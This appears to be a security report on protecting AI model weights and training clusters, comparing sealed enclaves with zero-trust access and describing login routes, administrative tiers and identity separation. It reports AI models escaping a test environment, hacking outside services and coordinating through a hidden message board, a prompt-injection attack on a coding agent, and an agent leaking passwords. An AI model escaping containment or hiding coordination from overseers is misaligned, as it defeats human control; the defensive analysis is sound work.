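The draft also calls the Weight Enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but it gives them interfaces for receiving code and answering requests. A strictly air-gapped system would have no such connections. How well the weights are protected depends on how well those interfaces work and on the hardware cap on outgoing data.

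The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Its ban on network links between enclaves, which is the main obstacle to distributed training, is also an open question. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure a long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row, but they say new evidence could change the requirement.

### What laboratories have disclosed

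There is little public evidence about laboratories' own practices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices at frontier AI organizations fall short of SL5. Thiergart mentioned in a May 2025 talk that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, where an enclave can't protect them.

Descriptions of OpenAI's security include elements of both models. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) names zero-trust architectures among the practices for Stargate, its data center project. That July, the Financial Times reported much stricter isolation, citing unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and blocked internet connections from internal systems by default. The Decoder's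 *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* describes the same policy as keeping systems offline unless someone approves a connection. Both articles retell the Financial Times story, so they don't confirm it independently.

Blocking egress by default is weaker than an air gap because the physical connection remains, and an approval or a configuration error can let traffic out.

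In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI staff later said the agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason for strengthening containment throughout training. The changes include tighter network isolation to make a compromised system less likely to reach the internet or internal networks, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. When OpenAI announced the changes on August 18, it had not yet published a full technical account, so outsiders couldn't tell whether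 the 2025 isolation measures had covered the test environment.

### The case for an enclave

The argument for sealing off the weights has three premises:

1. Attackers will sometimes take over a laptop while its user is signed in.
2. An access check can't reliably distinguish the attacker from the user.
3. The weights are too valuable to expose to any one user's session.

Therefore, laptops that people use for email should have no route to the weights.

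Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Zero-trust systems can weaken the second by checking the laptop for malware or requiring a hardware key, but an attacker can hide from the scan and wait for the user to touch the key. Supporters of zero-trust access have a better reply to the third, which is that they can keep the route open but restrict what the session may do, for example by letting it start approved evaluations but not read files. This would be enough if every system behind the gateway enforced the restriction, but the parallel file systems used in training clusters often don't, because they accept a user ID from any server that mounts them.

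Productivity is a more serious objection. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices, cameras and video conferencing wherever people can access the network. Anyone without the highest of its five clearance levels needs a constant escort there, which, taken literally, includes researchers at their own desks. In the talk itself, Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be workable. At OpenAI, access to projects "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing", one person told the Financial Times, adding that access later became more selective. OpenAI expects its August 2026 controls, which also include more monitoring, to add an average of 20 percent to the computing cost of some parts of training.

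Strict rules also create pressure for exceptions, because researchers need new packages, vendors need to repair equipment, and projects have deadlines. Each approved connection may be reasonable, but after a few years the enclave can have dozens of openings that nobody remembers approving. A company can give every exception an owner and an expiry date, and refuse to renew those that nobody defends. Zero-trust access has the same problem because permissions build up in its rules, though an enclave has fewer openings to list and each one exposes more. NSA's zero-trust guidance document *Network and Environment Pillar* tells organizations to keep a comprehensive inventory of approved systems before they write detailed access rules.

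Neither model alone does much to stop insiders. Thiergart's talk cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Google had developed BeyondCorp years earlier, but checks on users and devices can't stop someone from misusing legitimate access. An enclave has the same problem with the people inside it. The SL5 draft therefore requires two people to authorize sensitive operations on weights, at least one of whom must have the highest clearance. It also treats misaligned AI models as an insider threat but leaves specific measures against them to a later version.

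### The case for zero-trust access

The opposing argument starts inside the boundary:

1. Attackers will eventually get past any boundary.
2. Systems that trust their neighbors then let them move freely.
3. Every system can check who is making a request, and from which device.
4. Attackers don't control the service that confirms those identities.

Therefore, checks at every system limit an attacker, wherever the attack began.

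The attacks on Ray clusters and the flaws in BMCs support the first two premises. In both cases, an attacker who reaches one machine can often take over its neighbors because they accept commands from inside the network.

The third premise is false for much of a training cluster, because older BMCs and many power supplies and cooling controllers can't check a device certificate. Newer equipment could check more. However, Haddock reports that owners of high-performance computing systems and other experts interviewed by Macaulay and Bhasker expected the most advanced identity controls to be prohibitively expensive and continuous checks to slow down applications considerably. False alarms from automated security tools could also interrupt long jobs. These are expert judgments, not measurements, but they are consistent with how operators relax security inside clusters for speed.

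A company can put a gateway in front of equipment that can't check identities. The machines behind the gateway still accept connections from each other without checks, so they form a zone with one conduit. Zero-trust access to the oldest and most powerful equipment in the facility therefore still relies on the kind of boundary it was supposed to replace.

Zero-trust access concentrates risk in the identity provider when all applications rely on the same one. An attacker who becomes its administrator can impersonate anyone or register a new device as trusted, and an outage could lock everyone out at once. An enclave with its own accounts avoids this, but loses that advantage if the company connects it to the usual sign-in service to save staff a password.

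### MITRE's research network

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, is a difficult case for supporters of both sealed enclaves and zero-trust access. It publishes ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' techniques, but still lost control of NERVE, an unclassified research network that provides computing and storage for joint projects. Duo reports that MITRE launched NERVE in 2015 to help researchers work with outside laboratories and partners.

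In late December 2023, attackers linked to China entered NERVE through two previously unknown flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that gives remote users access to a private network. MITRE required a second factor at login, but the attackers bypassed it by hijacking the sessions of users who had already logged in. They also used a stolen administrator account to take control of the VMware software that ran NERVE's virtual machines. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describes how the attackers then created their own virtual machines, which didn't appear in the central management console. These machines connected to both the internet and NERVE's core administrative networks, creating a path between them that no network plan could have listed.

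MITRE had followed the vendor's and the government's advice on securing the Ivanti device, but it "did not detect the lateral movement" into VMware, according to a MITRE statement quoted in Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED*. MITRE found signs of the intrusion only in April 2024.

The attack does not seem to have spread to the office network. On April 19, MITRE (2024) reported no indication that it had affected the core enterprise network or partners' systems. The attackers tried to move further between mid-February and mid-March but failed to reach other resources, according to SecurityWeek's *VMware Abused in Recent MITRE Hack for Persistence, Evasion*. However, the April finding was preliminary, and MITRE's later announcement closing its internal investigation doesn't repeat it.

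If the finding is right, the separation between the two networks worked, but it protected the office network from the research network. An AI company mainly needs protection in the other direction, because NERVE corresponds to its training cluster, and losing that would be the worst outcome.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, called for zero-trust architectures with micro-segmentation, which divides a network into many small zones with their own rules. Those zones might have kept the attackers away from the VMware controls. A stricter identity check at the entrance alone probably wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had compromised the device that did the checking. BeyondCorp's proxy also faces the internet, and a similar flaw there could be just as damaging unless the systems behind it verify the user's device themselves. A sealed enclave would have had no remote-access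 device to attack, but the outside partners NERVE was meant for couldn't have connected to it.

### Zero-trust access in front of an enclave

A company can keep an enclave's perimeter and use zero-trust access to control who enters. SP 800-207 includes a version of this in which one gateway protects a group of resources. NIST recommends it for data centers and older applications that can't have a gateway for each system. But the gateway may not protect each resource individually, so the enclave still needs internal controls.

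Haddock describes a more detailed example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Secure Scientific Service Mesh. Users request computing, storage and network resources through an interface that checks their cryptographic identity, grants only the necessary permissions and isolates them from each other. A user can run a job through such an interface without logging in to a machine in the cluster.

Nevo suggests basing the degree of isolation on the kind of access people need. Those who need the most flexible access to highly sensitive material would work on an air-gapped network, while others could use programming interfaces that security staff have vetted and that limit how much data they return. This most inconveniences the few people whose sessions would do the most harm if hijacked.

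Zero-trust checks can also be used inside the enclave. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to verify each other's identity before exchanging data and to deny the host server access to sensitive memory, even if an attacker has full control of that server. Current hardware doesn't fully support this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the memory protection still depends on a secure area of the server's main processor.

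The example company could leave experiments with small models in its existing zones, behind a zero-trust gateway. The trillion-parameter model's checkpoints, and the servers that train and evaluate it, would move into an enclave with separate accounts and workstations. The gateway would let laptops send the enclave only requests to start an approved evaluation or read its scores. An attacker who controlled a researcher's laptop could waste GPU time and learn how capable the model is. To copy the weights, the attacker would have to get malicious code past the people who review and sign it, then find a way to send the data out. Researchers who debug the large training runs would have to leave their laptops outside and use a workstation in the enclave.

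## How researchers reach the cluster

With the trillion-parameter model in an enclave, most researchers still write code, run smaller experiments and read results in the ordinary zones, using the same laptops they use for email. One cell in the flow table covers all this traffic. It permits connections opened from the corporate zone to the access zone for logins and file transfers. Premise 3 of the argument for zoning requires each conduit to carry only what the company built it for. That is hard to achieve here because the usual login methods also carry network connections, editor software and commands of every kind.

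Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with 5,448 NVIDIA superchips, is a good public example. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) describe its access system in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*. The system follows NIST's zones and adds zero-trust checks.

### SSH through a login machine

SSH gives a researcher an encrypted command line on the cluster. The researcher keeps a private key on their laptop, and the cluster uses the matching public key to check that the researcher holds it. Code and data stay on the cluster until someone copies them elsewhere.

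At Isambard, a small program on the researcher's laptop opens a web page where the researcher signs in. The center's identity service looks up the researcher's projects and signs the researcher's public key to produce a certificate. The laptop then connects to a login machine through a bastion host. Staff outside the Isambard team can block one user or all users at the bastion.

The certificate lasts 12 hours, according to *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, a guide from BriCS, the Bristol center that runs the machine. The short lifetime helps little while an attacker controls the laptop, because the researcher renews the certificate by signing in every day. Once the company has replaced the laptop, however, a copied key stops working within 12 hours, even if nobody knows that the attacker took it.

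Some researchers use programs such as tmux to keep a session running on the login machine after they disconnect. BriCS forbids this because the session would continue after the certificate expires, and its ban on getting around certificates explicitly covers AI agents. An attacker won't follow the rule, and can also add a command to the researcher's login script or submit a job that runs for days.

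Keys without an expiry date are worse. In May 2020, attackers moved through supercomputing centers across Europe, probably with researchers' own SSH keys. Davenport (2026), who led the University of Bath's response, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that this was easy because researchers often have accounts at several centers, and SSH keeps a list of the machines they have visited, along with settings for reaching them. An administrator can't tell whether a user's private key has a passphrase, or even which computer it is on. Bath took its cluster offline for nine days. Afterwards, the British supercomputer ARCHER required a password as well as a key with a passphrase, according to Duo's *Stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks*.

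SSH can also forward other traffic. Port forwarding, for example, can make a Ray console available in a laptop's browser. Agent forwarding lets a researcher continue from the login machine to a third machine without copying a key. The login machine sends login requests back to the SSH agent, a program on the laptop that holds unlocked keys and uses them to answer. While the connection lasts, an attacker with root on the login machine can also use the agent to log in to other machines.

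BriCS tells users of one Windows program to allow agent forwarding. Isambard's standard setup uses a safer option, ProxyJump, in which the laptop itself authenticates to each machine along the way. The example company could disable both kinds of forwarding on its login machines to prevent careless use, but anyone with command-line access could still run their own program to relay traffic.

### Virtual desktops

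A virtual desktop runs in the access zone and sends a picture of its screen to the researcher's laptop, which sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Files and programs stay on the remote machine, and the keys for the rest of the cluster can stay there too. Someone who steals the laptop while it is switched off therefore gets no code or checkpoints.

An attacker who controls a researcher's laptop during a remote desktop session can open a terminal, type commands and read the output on the screen, because the remote desktop can't distinguish keystrokes sent by malware from those typed by the researcher. Many remote desktop products can also share the clipboard, local drives and printers with the laptop, which makes copying data easier. The company can turn these features off.

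A remote session has to show its screen on the researcher's laptop, and an attacker can use that screen to steal data. The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes. A program in the session that displays ten of them at once and replaces them ten times per second sends about a gigabyte per hour, if the picture stays sharp enough for malware on the laptop to decode. A small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so stealing it would take about 13 hours.

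A low data quota is easier to enforce on SSH sessions than on virtual desktops. RAND suggests one gigabyte per month, or about 45 megabytes per working day. That is more text than anyone could read, so the company could enforce the quota on command-line sessions. A virtual desktop's ordinary screen traffic, at two megabits per second, would use up the monthly quota in little more than an hour.

### Remote editing from a laptop

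A remote editor displays its window on the laptop, while a server component on the cluster opens files, runs commands and hosts most of the editor's extensions. Microsoft's *Remote Development using SSH* covers this setup for the Visual Studio Code editor. Source code can stay on the cluster, but the guide also explains how to mount the remote files as a local folder or synchronize a complete copy to the laptop. The editor can remember forwarded ports and reopen them in the next session.

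VS Code's server component can reach a cluster that has no internet access, because the user's laptop can download it and transfer it over SSH. The component can then browse the file system, edit files, open command lines and keep itself running, according to *VSCode’s SSH Agent Is Bananas*, a post from the cloud company Fly.io. Pawsey's *Visual Studio Code for Remote Development*, a guide from an Australian supercomputing center, warns that VS Code processes sometimes remain on login machines after users turn off their computers. These leftover processes are accidental, but they would make a malicious one harder to notice.

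An attack can travel from a researcher's laptop to the cluster or from the cluster to the laptop. VPNCentral's *VS Code Remote-SSH Attack Path Lets Compromised Developer Machines Reach Cloud Servers* describes an attack that starts on the laptop. VS Code writes a setup script to a temporary folder, then runs it on the remote machine. Malware can change the script before it runs. The researcher logs in as usual, including any second factor, and the altered script runs under the researcher's account. Microsoft reportedly considered this normal product behavior. An attacker with full control of the laptop could often do the same by typing into the session, but this method needs no stolen key and works even when the key is in a hardware device.

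A compromised server can also be used to attack the laptop that connects to it. While testing a client's defenses, the security company Calif took over a server that was supposed to be isolated. A developer was connecting to it with Cursor, an AI code editor based on VS Code. Calif's *Vibe Hacking* explains that, with the editor's default settings, an extension on the server could open a terminal on the developer's laptop and type commands into it. This gave the testers a path into the internal network.

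Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code Remote* page warns users to connect only to machines they trust, because a compromised one could run code on their laptop. The example company's rule against cluster machines opening connections to laptops doesn't prevent this, because the commands come back through the connection the laptop opened. A malicious package in the access zone could infect the laptop of every researcher who edits code there.

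Editors can at least limit what the server can do to the laptop. According to JetBrains' *Security model*, the company's remote editor lets the server change the laptop's clipboard only while the user is copying, and the user must confirm before the laptop opens arbitrary links. Calif suggests similar prompts before a remote extension can open a local terminal, but expects a complete fix to take much more work.

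### Browser workstations and hosted notebooks

Another option is to run the whole editor remotely and show it in a browser. Coder's *code-server Documentation* describes a program that does this with VS Code. The code stays on the server, and the laptop holds a session token and any files the researcher downloads. Browsers give web pages little access to the computer, so a compromised server would normally need a browser flaw or the user's help to run commands on the laptop.

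Hosted notebooks work in a similar way. *Deploying Jupyter Notebooks at scale on XSEDE resources for Science Gateways* (2018) describes a central service that submits a job for the researcher. When the job starts, the compute server opens an encrypted tunnel back to the service, which passes the notebook to the researcher's browser. The researcher never connects to the compute server directly, so the server needs no open ports. Isambard does much the same, but the researcher must first sign in through the identity service, and the notebook software checks the resulting token again.

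Notebooks that researchers start by hand are riskier. Thomas, Kandes and colleagues (2025) write in *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center considers a notebook a "backdoor into the user's account". The center's users were starting notebooks with default settings that sent the address and password over the network unencrypted. Guo and colleagues add that users on a shared login machine may be able to connect to ports that others have opened.

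An attacker can also target the notebook without taking over the laptop. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* cites CVE-2024-43805, a flaw in the JupyterLab interface that let a malicious notebook run a script in the browser when someone opened it. Such a script can act through the researcher's session.

Tunnels for remote editors need separate rules. BriCS provides a job script that starts a VS Code tunnel on a compute server so a researcher can edit code there. Microsoft's tunnel service relays the traffic, and the researcher signs in with a Microsoft or GitHub account, so the connection bypasses the cluster's login machines. In the example facility, the tunnel would fail because compute servers can't reach the internet, and the company should make sure nobody adds an exception for it.

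### One hijacked laptop on each route

The table assumes that the attacker controls the laptop while the researcher is signed in, and that the company has added no special restrictions.

| Route | What the attacker sees | What they can run | What they can copy out | What they can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | All files the account can read | Any command or job | Whole files, quickly | A key until its certificate expires, altered login scripts, running jobs |
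| Virtual desktop | Anything they can open on its screen | Any program the researcher could start | Screen images, and files if drives or the clipboard are shared | Programs and jobs left running |
| Remote editor | All files the account can read | Any command, including through the setup script | Whole files, quickly | Synchronized copies, malicious extensions, server processes |
| Browser workstation | Files available to the workstation | Commands in its terminal | Downloads and screen contents | A session token until it expires, altered files |
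| Hosted notebook | Files available to the notebook | Any code, within the job's limits | Downloads and notebook output | A session token until it expires, altered notebooks, running jobs |

All five routes exist to let researchers run code of their choice, so they differ much more in how quickly data can leave and what remains on the laptop than in what an attacker can run. Premise 3 is weakest for SSH and remote editors, because their connections carry files and forwarded traffic as well as commands. It comes closest to holding for a hosted notebook behind a gateway that blocks downloads and limits output.

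The company can still separate the routes by offering hosted notebooks and browser workstations to everyone, allowing SSH only where a notebook isn't enough, and banning remote editors that let the server control the laptop. Separate routes also help in an emergency. When VUB-HPC, a Belgian university's computing service, locked down its clusters in July 2026 because of a critical flaw, it canceled jobs with remote sessions that tunneled through its web portal but let other jobs continue.

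### Coding agents on laptops

A coding agent is an AI program that reads files, writes code and runs commands. On a laptop, it typically has the researcher's permissions, so it may be able to read SSH keys and use open connections to the cluster. An attacker who can influence the agent may therefore be able to reach the cluster without installing malware on the laptop.

In July 2026, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reported a demonstration by Mozilla's AI security program, 0DIN. It showed that a code repository that looked clean could be used to attack users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code through prompt injection, which places malicious instructions in the material an AI model works on. The attack could open a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker and accepts commands.

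Agents can also leak secrets with no attacker involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that couldn't find a configuration file while reviewing code. It instead read all the computer's environment variables, where programs often store passwords, and exposed live passwords.

Attackers can also get in through the software around the agent. On October 29, 2026, attackers replaced the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy for about 11 hours. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that this exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted SSH backdoor. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes an easier method. Several AI editors recommended extensions that didn't exist in their marketplace, so anyone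 could have registered the names and uploaded malware. Symantec found that new versions of Aoki, a data-stealing program, steal coding assistants' keys and tokens, according to Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*.

BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* tells researchers to run agents on their own computers, not on login machines. Researchers may ask an agent for commands but should check and enter the commands themselves. They shouldn't give it a private key or a permanent connection to the cluster. These rules keep a person between the agent and the cluster, but they don't technically prevent an agent from reading a key on the same laptop. They also make the agent much less useful, so researchers in a hurry will be tempted to ignore them.

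Many developers run agents on a remote server to protect their laptops. Calif's attack shows that a hijacked agent on the server may be able to reach the laptop through the editor. The example company would do better to run each agent as a job on the cluster, under its own account and with access to only one project's files. The researcher would supervise it from a browser. A malicious repository could then damage that project, but there would be no SSH keys to steal and no path to the laptop.

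### Slow routes and workarounds

A secure route has to be convenient enough that people use it. The San Diego center first taught its users about the risks and asked them to set up encryption or an SSH tunnel, but tunnels often dropped when idle and certificates took work to set up. Thomas and colleagues concluded that users who have to do something difficult to secure a notebook "will do the easy insecure thing they've always done". The center then built a service that creates an encrypted address automatically, and more than 60 participants used it in a 2020 summer course.

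Results at Isambard were similar. At a workshop in September 2024, 45 trainees ran notebooks through the new system simultaneously, and most liked that it felt like a cloud service. People who knew only traditional clusters were less enthusiastic, and Alam and colleagues admit that the zones can be confusing. Both accounts come from the teams that built the services, and neither includes a count of how many users kept to the secure route.

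Performance problems can also lead users to switch to a different route without anyone considering security. GWDG's *Remote development over SSH*, from a German computing center, asks users not to connect VS Code over SSH because it overloads the login machines. ARC's *Visual Studio Code (VS Code)* guide gives the same reason and recommends a tunnel instead. That solves the load problem but moves the connection to a path that the login machines don't control. Vendors' advice can have a similar effect. When an SSH key's passphrase makes VS Code's Git features hang, one fix Microsoft suggests is using a key without a passphrase.

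### Separate devices for sensitive work

The surest way to protect a session from an attacker who has hijacked a researcher's office laptop is to start it from a separate, dedicated device, so that the laptop has no session to steal. The dedicated device has no email, chat or general web browsing, runs only approved software, and connects only to the access zone or the enclave.

Researchers can use the dedicated device for the cluster and open a virtual desktop on it for email. This works much better than using a virtual workstation from the office laptop, which doesn't provide the same protection. A malicious attachment would infect the email desktop, which has no control over the device displaying it. The company would need to turn off the shared clipboard and drives, or the attachment might reach the device.

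Giving a company's 200 researchers a $2,000 device each would cost $400,000, about half a percent of the $78 million of computing power reportedly used to train GPT-4. Lost time probably costs more. If switching between computers takes each researcher ten minutes a day, the company loses about 33 hours of work daily, the equivalent of four full-time researchers. Support staff must also update the devices and replace broken ones quickly, or people will go back to their laptops.

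The example company can hand out second computers in stages. It should start with the people who debug the largest model and those who review and sign code for the enclave, because an attacker could do the most damage if one of their sessions were hijacked. Researchers who only run small experiments can stay on their office laptops and use hosted notebooks.

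## Administrative tiers and separate identity systems

A dedicated device protects a researcher's session from malware on the office laptop, but it doesn't fully protect the account, because help desk staff can reset the password from their own office laptops.

Most companies keep their accounts in a directory, a database of users, groups and machines that servers consult when someone logs in. A single sign-on service uses the directory to let people use many applications with one login. If the office and the cluster share a directory, an attacker who controls it can create an account, add it to a group with cluster access and log in through the access zone. The firewall can't stop this, because the attacker is using a permitted conduit with a valid account.

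Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* warns that relying on firewalls against attacks on administrators' access "consistently leads to failure". Microsoft bases this on nearly a decade of responding to such attacks. But customers call in responders after their defenses have failed, so this experience leaves out the attacks that firewalls stopped. Microsoft also sells identity products, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a firewall can't make up for a directory that an attacker controls.

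### Tiers and planes

An administrative tier is a level of control over systems whose credentials administrators must never expose to a lower level. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* has three:

| Tier | What its administrators control | Where they may not log in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The directory and the accounts in it | Ordinary servers and employees' workstations |
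| 1 | Servers and business applications | Employees' workstations |
| 2 | Employees' workstations | No restriction within the model |

Administrative tiers keep the most powerful administrator accounts off the least important machines, because a login can leave a password hash or login ticket in a machine's memory. An attacker who controls a workstation can break something on it, wait for an administrator to log in and fix it, and copy the hash or ticket. Someone who manages both the directory and ordinary servers therefore needs a separate account for each.

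The tiers cover only administrative accounts, as UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model* states. This leaves a gap in an AI facility, where a researcher with no administrative role may be allowed to read the weights.

Microsoft now reserves the tier model for isolated networks that run Active Directory, its directory for Windows. The successor, the enterprise access model, also covers cloud services, ordinary users, automated programs and AI agents. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* divides systems into three planes:

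| Plane | What it contains | In the example facility |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Identity systems and other systems that enforce access decisions | The directory, the sign-on service and the keys that sign login tokens |
| Management | Tools that deploy, configure and operate other systems | Administration servers, schedulers and the gateway to the BMCs |
| Data and workload | Applications, data and intellectual property | Checkpoints, training data and running jobs |

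Tier 0 became the control plane. Tier 1 split into the management plane and the administration of individual workloads, and Tier 2 became the pathways that people, programs and agents use to reach everything else. The names can confuse people who run clusters, because a cluster's orchestration control plane belongs in Microsoft's management plane. Signing keys belong in the control plane because anyone who holds one can forge logins, as the Storm-0558 group did to Microsoft in 2023.

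### The clean source principle

Both models are based on the clean source principle, which requires whatever controls a system to be at least as trustworthy as that system. Microsoft reasons that an attacker who gains control of one system also gains control of whatever that system controls. The principle also covers indirect control, so a system is only as secure as the least secure thing that controls it, whether directly or through other systems.

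In the example facility, this principle puts some ordinary equipment in the top tier. The directory server's BMC can restart the server from another disk, so it needs the same protection as the directory. So does the software that runs the directory's virtual machine. The backups also need it, because an attacker who can read a copy of the directory can try to crack its password hashes offline. *Protecting the keyboard*, a set of conference slides from the identity security company Semperis, extends the principle to management tools and the agents they install on servers.

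Few companies know all these relationships. Microsoft describes organizations with many thousands of them, some circular. Attackers often search them with automated tools. The example company can run the same search by listing which accounts and machines control which others, then looking for any path from an office laptop to the checkpoint store.

Microsoft allows one exception, which lets employees and partners use personal devices for ordinary work because the data at stake is usually worth little. It doesn't extend this to sensitive systems, and it disagrees with vendors who argue that an access management product can make up for a less secure device. Such products can hide passwords and record sessions, but malware on the device can still send keystrokes to the session, as it can with a virtual desktop.

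### Privileged access workstations

A privileged access workstation (PAW) is the administrator's version of the dedicated device for sensitive research. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes three levels of device:

| Level | Email and general browsing | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Yes | Users may install their own |
| Specialized | Yes | Only what administrators have approved |
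| Privileged | No | Only what the administrative task requires |

Users can still open a web browser on a PAW, but only to reach a short list of known sites, such as a cloud provider's administration page. They have no administrative rights on the PAW. They need a second account and a second computer for email, which Microsoft concedes is inconvenient.

Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* calls using one account or workstation for both kinds of work a potential "dangerous bridge" between common attacks and control of the whole company. This also creates a bridge between the facility's network zones that doesn't appear in any firewall rule and that a bastion host doesn't remove.

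PAWs are practical on a large scale. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reported that Microsoft had deployed 98,000 hardened devices for access to sensitive production systems. By November 2025, Microsoft required a locked-down device for all production access. An AI company would need far fewer. It should first give PAWs to the people who run the directory, the storage servers and the out-of-band network. The server that updates the PAWs should have the same protection, because an attacker on that server could install malware on every PAW at once.

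### From the help desk to the checkpoints

Premise 4 of the argument for zoning is that credentials found in the corporate zone give no administrative power beyond it. Suppose the example company hasn't yet built its enclave, and one directory serves all the zones. The attacker has moved from the first researcher's laptop to that of a help-desk worker. The worker can't log in to the cluster, but can reset the password of a senior researcher who manages a cluster group. Members of the group control the checkpoint store. The chain is:

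help-desk laptop → help-desk account → senior researcher's account → cluster group → checkpoint store

| Link | What the attacker does | Control that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop to help-desk account | Works through the employee's open session | A PAW for all password resets |
| Help-desk account to researcher's account | Resets the password and registers a new second factor | A rule that the help desk can't reset accounts with authority in the cluster |
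| Researcher's account to group | Adds an account the attacker already controls | A second person's approval for every new member |
| Group to checkpoint store | Reads, overwrites or deletes checkpoints | A separate production directory, the only one the store accepts |

Premise 4 fails once the company counts indirect control. It seems to hold if the company checks one permission at a time, because the help-desk account has no rights over storage. But if five researchers manage the group and twenty help-desk workers can reset their passwords, the security of the checkpoints depends on 25 people, although only five are listed as managers. The argument's conclusion also fails, because the attacker ends up with far more authority than the help-desk worker was given.

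A privileged access workstation (PAW) blocks malware at the first step of the attack, but it doesn't stop a caller who pretends to be the senior researcher and asks for a reset. According to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), 95 percent of internal users in the company's office environments had video-based identity checks, so that nobody needed to share a password during setup or recovery. The example company has only 200 researchers, so it could ask them to come to a desk in person for a reset.

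Limiting what the help desk can do protects against both malware and callers who impersonate staff, but someone must still help a senior researcher who loses a security key. A few administrators with privileged access workstations (PAWs) should handle those requests. Temporary group membership is a weaker control because an attacker who controls the senior researcher's account can renew it.

The separate directory is the most reliable of these controls because it still works when all the others fail. Resetting an office password doesn't change the production account. But the production directory needs its own process for lost passwords, because if the ordinary help desk handles those too, an attacker who persuades it to reset a password could again reach production.

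### Ways to organize identity

A company can build this separation to different degrees. The table assumes that an attacker fully controls the office directory, which is worse than controlling one help-desk account.

| Design | What the attacker gains in the cluster | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One directory with tiers | Everything the directory governs | Extra accounts for administrators |
| A production directory that trusts the office directory | The access of any office account admitted to the cluster | A second directory to run |
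| A wholly separate production identity | Nothing directly | A second account, and ideally a second device, for every user |

Administrative tiers make the office directory harder to compromise but don't limit the damage once an attacker has compromised it. In Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, each customer has at least one tenant, which is a separate set of users and settings. Microsoft's *Introduction to delegated administration and isolated environments* treats the tenant as the security boundary. A company can delegate parts of a tenant to different administrators, but those parts still depend on tenant-wide settings.

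The direction of a one-way trust is easy to get wrong. If the production directory trusts the office directory, researchers can conveniently log in to the cluster with their office accounts, but an attacker who controls the office directory can impersonate any of those researchers. If the office directory trusts the production directory instead, production accounts can receive access to office systems, and control of the office directory gives no access to production.

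Microsoft once recommended the second arrangement to customers. Administrators' accounts lived in a separate installation of Active Directory, nicknamed the Red Forest, which the main installation trusted. Microsoft has since retired that design. According to the identity specialist Mar-Elia, the old design focused on administration by IT staff, while its replacement also covers business applications and data. The one-way trust still makes sense for a cluster, where the company can name the small set of systems it wants to protect.

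For the most critical systems, Microsoft (2026) describes a dedicated tenant with its own administrators. Maximum isolation requires local accounts with separate credentials, and the organization can also issue separate devices. Every session then requires a phishing-resistant login and a device that meets the organization's rules. Microsoft recommends this where even well-protected shared systems leave an unacceptable risk. Otherwise, Microsoft (2026) considers a single production tenant ideal because it is simpler and easier for users.

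Microsoft's strategy guidance also recommends centralized control, which lets a company monitor logins in one place and update its rules quickly. An AI company has good reasons to want both centralized control and separate accounts for the enclave. It could keep the enclave's accounts in their own directory and use one tiered directory for the office and the small experiments. Only researchers who work inside the enclave would need a second account.

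Any of these designs also needs emergency accounts. NICC's *Securing Privileged Access* (2022), a presentation for British telecommunications companies, recommends at least two. They have permanent administrative privileges and don't belong to a particular person, so they still work after a configuration error, a lost second factor or the departure of a key employee. They are an exception to the usual advice to grant administrative privileges only for the duration of a task. The example company could keep the accounts' security keys in separate safes and raise an alarm whenever someone uses one of the accounts.

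### Midnight Blizzard's route into Microsoft

An attacker can cross between tenants without taking over anyone's laptop, as happened at Microsoft. In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, began guessing passwords in an old Microsoft test tenant. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the group tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts. It sent the attempts through home internet connections to avoid notice. The group got in through an account that had no second factor.

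The attackers then found and took over an old OAuth application, a program that can access an organization's data with its own token. It was a test application, but it had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The attackers created more OAuth applications and a new user in the corporate environment to approve them. Finally, they used the old application to grant the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.

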